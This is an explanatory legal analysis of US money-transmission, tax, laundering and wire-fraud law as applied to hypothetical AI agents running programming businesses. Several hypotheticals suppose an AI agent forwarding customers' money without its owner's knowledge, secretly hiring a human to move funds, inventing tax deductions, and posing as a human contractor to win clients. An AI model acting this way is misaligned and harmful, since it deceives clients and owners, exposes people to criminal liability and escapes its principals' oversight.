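The federal offense is section 1960 of Title 18. According to OpenJurist's *18 USC 1960*, it applies to anyone who knowingly runs, directs or owns all or part of an unlicensed money transmitting business, and carries up to five years in prison. "Unlicensed" has three alternative meanings, and a prosecutor needs to prove only one of them:

| Alternative | What makes the business "unlicensed" | What the defendant must know |
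|---|---|---|
| A: state license | It has no license in a state where operating without one is a crime | That the business moves money for others, but not that it needed a license |
| B: federal registration | It hasn't registered with FinCEN | The same, as courts have generally read it |
| C: criminal money | It moves money that comes from a crime or that someone intends to use for one | That the money comes from a crime; for money intended for a crime, the text doesn't say whose intention counts |

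Alternative C can apply even to a business with every license it needs. Alternative A became easier to prove in 2001, when Congress removed the requirement that a business "intentionally" operate without a license.

The result is unusual among the incidental crimes, since an owner who gives a bank a false answer is guilty only if she knows it is false, and criminal tax law requires willfulness. Suppose the informed owner reads her agent's plan to collect and forward payments for some other small businesses, thinks it sounds helpful, and approves it. She knows what the company is doing, which is enough for alternatives A and B even if she has never heard of a money transmission license. The deceived owner is safer because, if her agent starts forwarding money without telling her, she doesn't know that she owns a money transmitting business.

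The business must also move money for somebody else. The statute's definition "includes transferring funds on behalf of the public" (FindLaw, *18 U.S.C. § 1960*). In *United States v. Banki* (2012), the Second Circuit added that a money transmitting business must be an enterprise run for a fee or profit, not a single transaction. Mahmoud Reza Banki had received about $3.4 million from his family in Iran through an informal transfer network. The court threw out his section 1960 convictions because the trial judge hadn't explained this requirement to the jury.

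### Spending money of one's own

FinCEN's guidance of March 2013 divides people who deal in virtual currency into administrators, exchangers and users. An administrator issues a currency and can redeem it. An exchanger swaps virtual currency for dollars or for another virtual currency as a business. A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services. FinCEN generally regards administrators and exchangers, but not users, as money transmitters. It doesn't matter how the user got the currency, and FinCEN lists "earning" it as one way.

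An AI that receives $12,000 in cryptocurrency for its code and spends $5,000 of it on servers is doing what a user does. But a user has to be a person, so the user here would be whoever owns the money in the wallet. If nobody legally owns it, it is unclear whom the rule would apply to, though the AI still has not forwarded a customer's money.

Users can also sell their currency. In a 2014 ruling about people who mine bitcoin, FinCEN said a miner may convert bitcoin to dollars for its own purposes, pay debts with it, or distribute it to the miner's owners. The AI's company could therefore sell $4,000 of cryptocurrency through an exchange and pay the owner her profit without registering, although the exchange itself would need to register.

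FinCEN did warn about payments to third parties at the request of a seller or creditor. Suppose the company owes its server provider $5,000, and the provider asks it to send $2,000 of that to the provider's landlord. The company is spending its own money, but it is also paying the provider's rent on the provider's behalf. One such payment hardly makes the company a money transmitting business. An AI agent that agrees to every such request could put the company at greater risk of becoming one, especially if it charges for the service.

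Paying subcontractors usually doesn't require a license. If the AI charges a client $1,200 for a program and pays a human $300 to test it, the client is buying a tested program from the company, which buys the testing itself. The integral-service exception probably applies even if the invoice lists the $300 separately, because the company is selling the finished work, not a service of sending $300 to the tester.

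FinCEN's 2019 guidance applies the same approach to cryptocurrency wallets. Whether a company is a money transmitter depends on who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether an intermediary has "total independent control" over the value. A company qualifies if it holds customers' currency and moves it on their instructions, but not if it supplies only a second key that customers need, along with their own, to approve a payment.

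A developer could supervise an AI agent's spending by holding a second key to its wallet and refusing payments that looked wrong. Under the guidance, he would need no license because he couldn't spend the money by himself. If he instead held all the keys to the wallets of 50 customers' agents, he would look much more like a money transmitter.

### Where a license becomes necessary

Pooling customers' money is one way a company can come to need a license. Suppose the owners of four other agents each send the programming company $1,500 a month. The AI uses $5,700 of the $6,000 to pay their server bills and keeps the remaining $300. The company is now accepting money from some people and delivering it to others for a fee. The exception for payment processors requires an agreement with the seller who receives the money, but the AI has agreements only with the owners.

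The AI could easily avoid this by renting the servers in the company's name for $5,700 and selling the four owners computing time for $6,000. The cash flows would be the same, but the company would be reselling a service and would owe the $5,700 itself. If one of the four didn't pay, the company would bear the loss. Changing only the wording of the invoices wouldn't be enough, because a prosecutor would look at who really owed the bills.

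Swapping currency for clients can also require a license, and it might begin as a favor. A client who owes $1,200 sends $2,200 and asks for the other $1,000 back in cryptocurrency. The AI sends $980 worth and keeps $20, a 2% fee. If it does this for customers as a business, it is an exchanger, however small the amounts. The federal rules exempt a natural person who transmits money infrequently and not for profit, but an LLC isn't a natural person and the AI is charging a fee.

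One person working alone can qualify as an exchanger. In 2019, FinCEN fined Eric Powers about $35,000 after he advertised online that he would buy and sell bitcoin and completed more than 1,700 transactions without registering. An AI could complete that many transactions much faster because it can answer every message at any hour.

The paid helper matters most for AI-controlled earning. Suppose the AI has only a cryptocurrency wallet, but its clients want to pay in dollars. It hires a woman to receive their payments, $12,000 a month, in her own bank account. She keeps 5%, or $600, buys cryptocurrency with the rest and sends it to the wallet. She is accepting money from some people and sending it elsewhere, regularly and for a fee. The AI doesn't need to be a person for her to be a transmitter, because the definition covers sending money to "another location or person".

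The helper's best defense is that she has only one customer and so doesn't serve "the public". This is reasonable, but the argument gets weaker if she moves money for several agents. Unlike the helper, who puts somebody else's money through her own account, an ordinary bookkeeper avoids the problem by paying the company's bills from the company's account.

Section 1960 requires relatively little knowledge, and this helper knows she is forwarding money. If her state requires a license, she can be guilty even if she thinks the work is honest and the clients are happy with their code. If the AI set up the arrangement without any human's knowledge, she may be the only person who has committed a crime.

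If a court convicts her under section 1960, it must also order forfeiture of property "involved in" the offense, which can include the money she transmitted as well as her fees. Over a year, she could forfeit $144,000 of honest earnings rather than just $7,200 in fees. An innocent owner could ask the court to return their share, but an AI without an owner has no legal title to the money.

In the UK, a firm needs authorization to provide payment services only if it provides them "as a regular occupation or business activity". Under the US rule, a money services business need not operate regularly. Someone in the UK who forwards one payment might therefore not need authorization, but the woman who does it every month probably would.

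### Are copies of one AI one person or several?

Suppose the $12,000 a month keeps sixteen copies of the agent running, and one copy collects the fees while another pays for the servers. The second copy might seem to be moving the first one's money.

The definition refers to persons, and the copies aren't persons, so whether a license is needed depends on who owns the money. If all sixteen copies work for the same LLC, the money they move among themselves belongs to that LLC, and nobody is transmitting it for anyone else. The LLC doesn't need a license for this, just as two departments of a company don't need one to share a bank account.

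The situation is different when copies of an agent have different owners. Suppose two strangers each run a copy of the same agent, and the first owner's copy collects $3,000 from the second owner's clients and forwards it to the second owner for a fee. Even if the copies are identical, the money has passed through one person's business on behalf of another.

The difficult case is one owner with sixteen companies, which is quite plausible because Meow Technologies advertises that each agent can run its own LLC. If one company collects the income of the other fifteen and pays all their bills, it fits the literal definition of a money transmitter because each LLC is a separate legal person. But it doesn't look much like a service to the public, and a prosecutor would struggle to say who the customers were. The owner could avoid the argument by running all the agents through one company.

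Copies of an AI that hold only wallets and have no owner may not involve any person at all. But FinCEN's 2019 guidance says that when a decentralized application (software that runs on a blockchain) performs money transmission, the definition of money transmitter will apply to the application, its owners or operators, "or both". FinCEN was therefore willing, at least in guidance, to apply the definition to software. If legislators made each copy of an AI a legal person, payments between copies could require licenses that they don't require now.

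### Enforcement since April 2025

On April 7, 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo called "Ending Regulation by Prosecution". Cohen, Wible and colleagues explain in *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets* that the memo told federal prosecutors to leave the regulation of digital assets to regulators. It also told them not to charge violations of alternatives A and B in digital asset cases unless the defendant knew about the requirement and willfully broke it. The law firm Pillsbury thought the memo's practical effect might be limited.

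The memo makes a federal charge under those alternatives unlikely for a helper who forwards cryptocurrency and has never heard of a license. It doesn't help a helper who forwards only dollars. It might not help the owner either, if her agent told her in writing that the plan needed a license and she approved it anyway. The memo is only policy, so another administration could withdraw it. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so they could still charge someone in 2031 for what she did in late 2026.

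Nor does the memo change what banks must report, even if no prosecutor would take the case.

Roman Storm's case tested how far section 1960 extends to people who write software. Storm helped create Tornado Cash, which lets people put cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new address, making it hard to link deposits to withdrawals. Prosecutors said that criminals had moved more than $1 billion through it. Storm argued that he never controlled the users' money, which would be a strong argument under FinCEN's 2019 guidance. In 2024 the trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, ruled that section 1960 doesn't require control of the money.

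After the Blanche memo, prosecutors dropped the claim that Storm had failed to register and relied on alternative C. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. In September, Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. By then Matthew Galeotti, who was running the Justice Department's Criminal Division, had announced that the division would not approve new charges under alternative C against developers of truly decentralized software who had no custody or control of users' assets.

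The two founders of Samourai Wallet, another service for hiding the path of cryptocurrency, pleaded guilty in 2025 to a similar conspiracy and were sentenced to five and four years in prison. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran a mixing service. His charges included unlicensed money transmission as well as laundering.

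These cases all involve other people's money, much of it criminal. They have little bearing on a programming business that spends its own fees, but are more relevant to a developer whose agent starts pooling strangers' funds. Galeotti's assurance might not cover that developer, because it is an open question whether an agent that holds the keys gives its developer custody.

A House bill, U.S. Congress' *Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act* (2026), would limit section 1960 to someone who "exercises control over currency, funds, or other value" and also runs or owns the unlicensed business. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the bill as a response to years of uncertainty for developers who never hold their users' money. The bill was introduced and sent to committee on the same day in February, and Congress Docket's *Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act* (2026) shows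 no later action.

The bill could leave nobody guilty when only an AI controls a business's funds. At present, an owner in name only can be guilty if she knows that her company forwards customers' money, because the offense covers anyone who knowingly "owns all or part" of the business. Under the bill, she could argue that she has no login and that only the AI controls the funds. The sponsors were presumably thinking of programmers, not fronts for an AI, and they could fix this by also covering anyone who lets software control the funds.

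A much larger bill, the Clarity Act, would set rules for the whole digital asset market. Its July 2026 Senate text included a safe harbor so that developers who don't hold customers' assets would not be treated as money transmitters, according to The Block's *Senate releases latest version of Clarity Act including software developer protections* (2026). Some law enforcement groups warned that this could hinder investigations. The House passed a version 294–134 in 2025, but a Senate vote to take up the bill failed 49–50 on September 15, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Could Help Crypto Firms* (2026). The bill still hadn't passed by mid-November, when Daodu assessed its chances in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026).

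Section 1960 therefore still has no explicit control requirement. The most recent amendment in the legislative history that PolicyRisk reproduces is from 2006, when Congress deleted an accidentally repeated "to be used".

### Who would be tempted to move other people's money?

A business with an ordinary bank account has little reason to commit this offense. Both the informed owner's company and the deceived owner's company can receive dollars, pay suppliers and buy cryptocurrency in their own names. The $300 from pooling is small next to the $12,000 from programming, though an AI might still offer to forward payments because the fees look like easy income.

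An AI will be most tempted to pay a person to receive and forward money when it has only a cryptocurrency wallet and its clients or suppliers insist on dollars. It can't open an account in its own right. Even then, it could limit itself to clients who pay in cryptocurrency and suppliers who accept it. It would lose some business, but it wouldn't need the helper, and there might be no institution involved that had to report anything.

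Whether an owner in name only needs a license may depend on whose account receives the fees. If they go into the company's account and the company pays its developer for his software, the company is spending its own money, even if she lied to the bank about who owns it. If they go into her personal account and she forwards them to the developer in exchange for $500 a month, she is probably a money transmitter as well as a front.

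## Who owes tax on the income, and when is not paying a crime?

An AI can't owe income tax, because US law imposes that tax only on individuals, companies, estates and trusts. The $144,000 that the programming business takes in over a year usually belongs to somebody who can owe tax, even if she never made a decision about the money. Not paying is a crime only if she knows she has a duty to pay and deliberately doesn't.

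### Whose income is it?

US courts generally tax income to the person who earns it. In *Lucas v. Earl* (1930), a man had promised his wife half of everything he made, but the Supreme Court taxed him on all of it. This rule is awkward to apply when an AI does the work, so a vending machine is a better comparison. Its owner owes tax on the money it brings in even if she never visits it, because the machine and the sales are hers.

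In the example, the clients hire the company, so the income belongs to the company or its owner. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, normally treats the profit of an LLC with a single owner as the owner's own income. If the LLC chooses to be taxed as a corporation, it files its own return and pays 21% of its profit in tax. The deployer, the person who set up the AI and keeps it running, owes tax only on what the company pays him, unless he is really the owner.

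Suppose the AI spends $5,000 a month on servers and software, or $60,000 over the year, which leaves a profit of $84,000. The owner owes about $11,900 in self-employment tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare. Federal income tax brings her total to roughly $18,000 if she is single and has no other income.

An AI that earns money to buy computing power might leave no profit. If it spends the whole $144,000 on servers it uses to write code for clients, the owner owes no tax, but she still has to file a return because her gross income is so large. If half of the money pays for copies of the AI that do something unrelated to the business, she probably can't deduct that half, so she would owe tax on $72,000 that no person received.

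| Variant | Who owes tax on the profit | What the person on the papers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Informed owner | She does | Declare the income and costs on her own return |
| Deceived owner | She does, without knowing it | The same |
| Owner in name only, for a hidden human | The hidden human | Declare her fee |
| Owner in name only, with only the AI behind her | Probably she does | Probably declare all of the income |
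| False identity | The human behind it, if there is one | Nothing: she doesn't exist, or she is a victim |
| Wallet only | Whoever can take the money; possibly nobody | There are no papers |

A person who fronts for an AI, with no other person behind her, might collect $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, but could owe nearly twice that in self-employment tax on the profit. She could argue that the income was never hers because she had no control over the money. Courts do consider control when they decide whose income something is, but the IRS would have nobody else to bill.

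In the wallet variant, a developer who kept a copy of the keys can take the money whenever he likes, so he would find it hard to deny that it is his. If no human can reach the money, there may be no taxpayer, and then nobody has failed to pay. This differs from a case where a taxpayer exists but the IRS can't find him.

### Three offenses and the need for willfulness

Three sections of Title 26, the federal tax code, cover most tax crimes:

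| Section | What it punishes | Must someone owe tax? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7201 | Trying to evade tax | Yes | 5 years |
| 7203 | Not filing a return, or not paying | Not for a failure to file | 1 year |
| 7206 | Signing a false return or other tax document under penalty of perjury, or helping to prepare a false one | No | 3 years |

Someone who just files no return breaks section 7203. The Supreme Court held in *Spies v. United States* (1943) that evasion under section 7201 also requires an active step, such as keeping a second set of books or hiding where income comes from. Paying a front to pose as the company's owner would probably count, so the hidden human is the clearest tax evader in the example if he doesn't declare the profit.

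All three sections require willfulness. In a passage that Law.co reproduces, the Supreme Court said that the word means the same in the misdemeanor and felony sections and requires more than "careless disregard for the truth". The leading case is *Cheek v. United States* (1991). John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing returns after he came to believe that wages were not income. The trial judge told the jury that this belief was a defense only if it was objectively reasonable. The Supreme Court disagreed. Willfulness is the "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty", so a sincere misunderstanding of the law is a defense even if it is unreasonable. But Cheek couldn't rely on his view that the tax laws were unconstitutional, because a person who holds that view knows what the law requires. A second jury convicted him.

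If the front who works for an AI sincerely believes that she owes tax only on her $6,000 fee, she may therefore have an $18,000 tax bill but no criminal liability. The developer with a copy of the wallet keys has a related defense, because no court has settled who owns an AI's earnings. In *United States v. Critzer* (1974), an appeals court threw out the conviction of a Cherokee woman who hadn't reported income from reservation land, because even government agencies disagreed about whether she owed tax on it. The developer's defense would fail if his messages showed that he thought the money was his.

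### Why the deceived owner probably commits no crime

Suppose the deceived owner thinks her side project makes $500 a month. She declares $6,000 and leaves out the other $78,000 of profit, which she doesn't know about. Her return is wrong, but she believes it is true, so she hasn't violated section 7206. She also isn't trying to evade tax, and she has filed a return. She was careless not to check the account, but carelessness isn't enough to make her error willful.

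She still owes the tax. The IRS can collect it with interest, and often with a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, without proving that she knew about the income.

Learning the truth in September doesn't turn the return she signed in April into a crime. But if she then leaves the income off next year's return, or tells the IRS the account isn't hers, she can no longer say she didn't know.

Her defense is weaker if the agent prepares her return and reports the full $84,000, but claims invented expenses to cancel it out. Courts allow juries to infer that people know what is in the returns they sign. If she really didn't read the return and the AI invented the expenses on its own, nobody acted willfully. A developer who told the AI to invent them can be guilty under section 7206 of helping to prepare a false return, even though she knew nothing about it.

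### The false statement at the start

A tax crime can also happen before the business earns anything. American clients usually ask a new contractor for Form W-9, which gives a name and a taxpayer number, and banks collect the same information when a customer opens an account. The signer certifies under penalty of perjury that the number is correct and that she is a US citizen or other "U.S. person", a term that includes American companies.

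The informed owner can sign the form truthfully even if the AI writes all the code, because the form has no question about who does the work. But a single-owner LLC has to put its owner's name on the first line, so the form is false if it names a front for a hidden human. An AI couldn't truthfully sign for itself, because it isn't a US person.

A willfully false certification can violate section 7206 on its own if the falsehood is material. A wrong name or number normally is material, because the IRS uses both to match payments to taxpayers. The offense is complete when she signs, so paying all the tax the following April doesn't undo it.

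A contractor who sells services, however, usually doesn't have to sign the certification unless the IRS has said she gave a wrong number before. Many clients ask for a signature anyway. If she doesn't sign, she makes no statement under penalty of perjury, though a false number might still be part of a fraud. An account that pays interest does require the signed certification, so a bank is more likely than a client to have a document that supports this charge.

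Clients use the form to tell the IRS what they paid. For 2026, a business generally has to report any contractor it pays $2,000 or more, and each of the ten clients pays $14,400. But if they pay through an online marketplace or payment app, that service has to report the payments instead, and federal law requires it to do so only when they total more than $20,000 and there are more than 200 transactions. Ten clients paying monthly make 120 transactions a year, so the IRS might receive no report of the income.

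### Is tax evasion a predicate offense?

Tax evasion is a predicate offense for money laundering in much of the world. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, added tax crimes to its list of predicate offenses in 2012. A 2018 EU directive requires the member states it binds to treat tax crimes as predicates, as each state's own law defines them. In the UK, any crime can be a predicate, and the Proceeds of Crime Act treats a person who gains a financial advantage from a crime as having obtained a sum of money equal to that advantage. Someone who evades £10,000 of tax is therefore treated as having obtained £10,000, even if she earned all her income honestly.

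In US law, by contrast, a laundering charge under section 1956 of Title 18 requires proceeds of a crime on a statutory list, and The Tax Adviser notes that tax crimes "in and of themselves" are not on it. The list is otherwise broad. The Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* (2026) considers an old estimate of about 250 listed offenses far too low, because the list includes many state and foreign crimes.

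The statute does mention tax evasion, which probably causes some of the confusion, but as the purpose of a transaction rather than the source of the money. In the text current in November 2026, the U.S. Code's *Laundering of monetary instruments* punishes anyone who deals in the proceeds of a listed crime "with intent to engage in conduct constituting a violation of section 7201 or 7206".

Suppose the deployer has his AI bill clients $20,000 for work it never did, then moves the money through a friend's account to keep it off his tax return. He has committed this offense, because the $20,000 is the proceeds of wire fraud, which is on the list, and he moved it to evade tax. If the clients had received working code, moving the money for the same reason would not have been this offense, because he would have earned it legally.

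### Can honest income become proceeds?

Prosecutors have tried to get around the list by charging tax evasion as mail or wire fraud, both of which are on it. They argue that a taxpayer who sends the government a false return cheats it out of the tax, and that the tax she keeps is the proceeds of the fraud. Two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about this argument.

In *United States v. Khanani* (2007), the managers of a clothing business had paid unauthorized workers with cash skimmed from sales of jeans, and the business paid no employment tax on the wages. Prosecutors argued that the savings on tax and labor were "proceeds" of crime. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld the trial judge's decision to acquit the defendants of conspiracy to launder money. It held that "proceeds" doesn't cover revenue "indirectly derived from labor or from the failure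 to remit taxes". The business's money came from selling jeans. On this reasoning, the AI's fees come from selling code, and they don't become proceeds of crime if the owner later misreports them to the IRS.

*United States v. Yusuf* concerned a family that ran three supermarkets in the US Virgin Islands. Prosecutors alleged that the family left $60 million of sales off its returns for the territory's 4% tax on gross receipts, mailed the false returns and sent money to Jordan to hide it. The unpaid tax would have been about $2.4 million. Judge Roth (2008), writing for the Third Circuit, held that the unpaid tax was the proceeds of mail fraud, even though the money had come from selling groceries. The court reasoned in part that the statute's list of crimes includes hiding assets in a bankruptcy. A debtor may have acquired those assets honestly, so the statute must cover money unlawfully kept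 as well as money unlawfully obtained.

While the family was asking the Supreme Court to hear the case, the Department of Justice told the Court in a May 2009 brief, *Yusuf v. United States*, that a pending bill would "remove any possible doubt" by defining proceeds to include property "retained" through a crime. Congress passed the bill that year, and the Congressional Research Service confirms that the definition now covers property obtained or retained. This makes *Yusuf* much the stronger precedent today. The Senate's version of the bill would also have made it laundering to send money abroad to evade tax, but the current statute has no such offense.

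The new definition did not add tax evasion to the list, so a prosecutor still needs mail fraud, wire fraud or another listed crime. If the owner of the programming business files an online return that omits her profit, the $18,000 she keeps could be the proceeds of wire fraud, and moving it to a hidden account could be laundering. The other $126,000 is not criminal proceeds. If she files nothing, there is no false return to support a fraud charge, and her income is much harder to treat as proceeds.

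The supermarket family warned that the government's theory would expose anyone who knowingly files a false return to a laundering charge. The Department of Justice replied that section 1956 also requires a later transaction with a further purpose, such as concealment. This is only a partial answer, because section 1957 prohibits knowingly depositing or spending more than $10,000 of criminal proceeds, even without a further purpose.

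Policy provides more protection. Under the Department of Justice's *Criminal Tax Case Procedures*, local prosecutors need approval from Washington to bring mail or wire fraud charges over federal tax. They won't get it for a case about one person's taxes unless the circumstances are unusual, and the department doesn't allow such charges to "convert routine tax prosecutions" into laundering cases. The owner who hides $84,000 of profit has committed a routine tax crime, so she would most likely face charges under Title 26 alone.

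### What a bank can see

The bank's duty to report doesn't depend on the list of predicate crimes. When honestly earned fees arrive, before any tax is due, they don't fall under the part of FinCEN's rule that covers illegal funds. After a false return, the $18,000 still in the account arguably does, though the rule's text in eCFR has no equivalent of the word "retained".

If she splits up cash deposits to avoid a bank's cash report, the evasion limb applies even if she only wants to hide lawful income from the IRS. Otherwise, the regulators' rule on suspected federal crimes fits best.

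All of this assumes that the bank suspects something. It sees $12,000 arrive each month, and it might notice that the company never pays the IRS. But the owner could be paying from her personal account, or could owe nothing after deducting the cost of the servers. The bank might see her tax return if she applied for a loan, but this business doesn't need one. The IRS might tell the bank that a customer's name and taxpayer number don't match, which suggests a false identity. It might also order the bank to hand over money for an unpaid tax bill, but that shows only that she has a debt, and many people with tax debts have committed no crime.

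In *Yusuf*, the Bank of Nova Scotia in St. Thomas filed a SAR in 2001 because the supermarkets had deposited $1,920,000 in $50 and $100 bills over four days. The FBI discovered the unreported sales only when it investigated. The AI's business would need more than thirteen years to take in that much, and its clients pay electronically.

### How tax investigators use the reports

Tax investigators rely on banks' reports. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) covers IRS Criminal Investigation, the branch that pursues tax and related financial crimes, for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. In 88.6% of the investigations the branch opened, the main subject had at least one filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, and in 79.7% the subject had a SAR. Investigators searched SARs about 2.2 million times. Teams in 94 federal court districts also meet regularly to review the reports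 and pass on leads (IRS, 2026).

Far fewer investigations, about one in ten, began with a SAR. A filing led to 11.7% of investigations, and a SAR was the source in 89.3% of those. In most cases, the reports seem to help investigators who already have a suspect.

Over three years, 99% of investigations into refund fraud and similar false claims involved a subject with a filing, but only 63% of those into employment tax evasion did. A false refund claim brings in money that a bank can find suspicious, while an employer who doesn't pay over her workers' tax keeps money already in her account. Untaxed programming income is closer to the employer's case.

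These percentages also exclude evaders who were never investigated. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in *Tax Fraud* (2026) that federal tax fraud causes losses of $116 billion to $304 billion a year. IRS Criminal Investigation identified almost $4.5 billion of tax fraud in fiscal 2025, according to *Criminal Investigation's Support of Other Federal Agency Task Forces* (2026), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). That is about 1.5% to 4% of the estimated loss, although the IRS also stops some fraud without a criminal investigation. Between May 2025 and March 2026, Criminal Investigation agents spent more than 353,000 hours helping with immigration enforcement and policing in Washington and Memphis. TIGTA found no notable fall in the number of investigations they opened, but calculated that those hours could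 have covered about 313 tax cases from start to finish.

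## Is it fraud to do good work while posing as a person?

If an AI writes sound code under a human name, its owner may be committing fraud or may be breaking no law. That depends mainly on how much the human name mattered to the client, and US courts haven't settled how much it has to matter. Defrauding the clients would make all of the programming business's $144,000 a year proceeds of crime, whereas a false tax return might do so for only $18,000 of it.

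### What a prosecutor has to prove

Section 1343 of Title 18 punishes wire fraud with up to 20 years in prison. Its elements are roughly these:

1. Someone devised a scheme, or intended to.
2. The aim was to obtain money or property.
3. The means were false or fraudulent pretenses, representations or promises.
4. The falsehood was material, meaning that it could matter to the victim's decision.
5. The person intended to defraud.
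6. The scheme used a wire communication, such as an email or an online payment, that crossed a state or national border.

Almost any software business meets the last requirement, and the $1,200 each client pays monthly is obviously money. The scheme doesn't have to work. If a client sees through a fake profile and hires someone else, the person behind it may already have committed the offense.

Only a human being can have the intent that fraud requires. If an owner reads her agent's profile, sees that it uses the name Anna Miller and claims twelve years of experience, and leaves it online, she knows that clients are hiring someone who doesn't exist. If no human knows this, there may again be no offense, so the examples below assume that someone does.

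### Good paintwork and a false supplier

Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for Alpha Painting and Construction, which won work on Philadelphia's Girard Point Bridge and 30th Street Station. Pennsylvania's transportation department, PennDOT, was paying partly with federal grants, which required it to reserve a share of the work for small businesses whose owners are socially and economically disadvantaged. Kousisis told PennDOT that Alpha would buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from one such business, Markias.

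Markias never supplied any paint. Alpha's real suppliers sent their invoices through Markias, which added a few percent and passed them on, earning about $170,000. Alpha did the painting to PennDOT's satisfaction and made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

A jury convicted Kousisis and Alpha of wire fraud. They argued that PennDOT had received the paintwork it paid for, so they couldn't have schemed to defraud it of money. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) and upheld the convictions, holding that a person who uses a material lie to get someone into a transaction can be guilty of wire fraud even if he never meant to cause a financial loss.

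Justice Barrett, writing for the Court, started with the statute's text, which mentions obtaining money but not loss. An art collector who pays six figures for a sculpture has still obtained it. The painters replied that fraud had always implied a loss, but the older cases didn't support this. In 1840 Maine's highest court upheld a guilty verdict against a man who had traded away a horse by pretending it was a particular one, "the Charley", even though he maintained that his horse was just as good. Courts also often let a deceived buyer cancel a contract without proving a loss, though she had to prove one if she sued for damages.

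Before this ruling, several federal appeals courts had required more to prove fraud than a lie that led someone to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that a victim may now get her money's worth and still be injured, because she spent the money in reliance on lies. That removes the AI's most natural defense, that the code works and the price was fair.

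### What doesn't count as property

A different defense is still available, because the fraud has to be aimed at the victim's money or property. Louis Ciminelli's construction company won a $750 million project in Buffalo, New York, after he and two associates drafted bidding documents that favored the company. Prosecutors argued that the scheme had deprived the nonprofit running the bidding of "potentially valuable economic information". In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that theory because the information someone needs to make a sensible economic decision isn't property.

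A client's right to know who writes her code is therefore not property under section 1343, so a prosecutor who argued only that she chose without the full facts would lose. He could instead argue that the owner used a false identity to get her $1,200, a theory *Kousisis* allows.

*Ciminelli* is more useful when the lie gains something other than money. If the AI poses as a person to get a five-star review, the client who writes it gives up no property. A business license is similar, because the Court doesn't treat the government's power to issue licenses as property, though lying to get one may break another law.

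### How much does the lie have to matter?

The Court acknowledged that plenty of ordinary sales talk is false, and relied on materiality to keep it out of criminal court. But it left open what materiality means in a wire fraud case, because Kousisis and Alpha had never disputed that their lies were material. The two sides had proposed different tests:

- **The traditional test.** A lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do, or if the liar knew or should have known that this particular person would.
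- **The essence-of-the-bargain test.** A lie is material only if it goes to the very essence of what the parties agreed.

Oddly, the government proposed the stricter test and the defendants proposed the looser one. The government may have wanted to reassure the justices that its theory of fraud had limits.

Justice Thomas doubted that the painters' lies would meet the stricter test. The contracts, which ran to more than a thousand pages, were for repairing bridges, and the choice of supplier did not affect the repairs. He cited an earlier case in which the Court refused to treat every condition of a government contract as material and gave the example of a rule that contractors must buy American-made staplers. He also suggested that if cheating on the supplier rule was widespread and the government kept paying, it might not care much about the rule.

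Justice Sotomayor thought the lies were plainly material. The contracts called the supplier rule material, PennDOT devoted a phase of the bidding to it, and the federal money depended on it. She quickly dismissed the point about widespread cheating, because it isn't a defense that many others do the same.

Justice Gorsuch worried that the majority's reasoning could make a babysitter guilty of wire fraud. In his example, parents ask her over the phone whether she has a criminal record, and she says no because she is embarrassed about an old burglary conviction. She looks after the children perfectly and the parents pay her. Her lie was deliberate and material, and it got her the job, so he couldn't see what would save her. He would also require, for a conviction, that the victim not receive what the defendant promised. He thought the majority's contrary remarks in a footnote don't bind later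 courts, but the majority called them essential to its holding.

Another of his examples is closer to the case of an AI programmer. A bulk-mail company promises an expensive delivery service, uses a cheaper one and still delivers on time. An appeals court in New York found no fraud in a case like this because the customers received the benefits they could reasonably expect. If a business promises a human programmer and uses a cheaper AI that does the job equally well, its owner could make the same argument.

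Sotomayor agreed that *Kousisis* didn't have to settle cases in which the seller delivers exactly what he promised but lies about something else to close the deal. Her examples include a developer who wins a house by claiming he wants to raise a family there, then pays full price. She thought Kousisis was more like someone who sells a Yankees fan tickets that turn out to be for the Mets. The tickets may be worth the same, but the fan didn't get what he was buying.

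When an AI sells programming work under a human name such as "Anna Miller", it is hard to say whether the lie only helps make the sale or also misrepresents what is being sold. If the client is buying a program that sorts her invoices, and it does, she gets what she paid for despite the lie. But if she is paying for a person's work, the AI has delivered something different from what she bought.

### Would a client care who wrote the code?

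A client could have good reasons to care whether her programmer is a person. She may be sending the programmer her company's source code or customer records, and if the AI runs on another firm's servers, that data goes there too. She may want someone to answer for mistakes, and a person who doesn't exist can't appear in court or explain why the payroll system failed. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a client who pays for code that no human wrote may be unable to stop a competitor from copying it. She also needs to know whom she is paying, because sanctions law prohibits payments to certain people and countries.

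On the other side, code is unusually easy to judge on its merits, because the client can run it, test it and have someone else review it. If she chose the lowest bid, never asked about the programmer and came back for more, a jury could reasonably conclude that she wanted only working software. Accountability and sanctions also have less to do with the AI than they seem to. If a real US company with a real owner signs the contract, the client has someone she can sue and lawfully pay, even if an AI wrote the code.

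Posing as a person could become less material as AI-written work becomes normal. A reasonable client who assumes that any programmer uses AI won't attach much importance to being told otherwise. Thomas's point about widespread breaches supports this, particularly if clients learn the truth and go on paying. But the lie could still matter in some cases, because a client who expects a programmer to use AI may also expect a person to read the code before sending it and take the blame if it fails.

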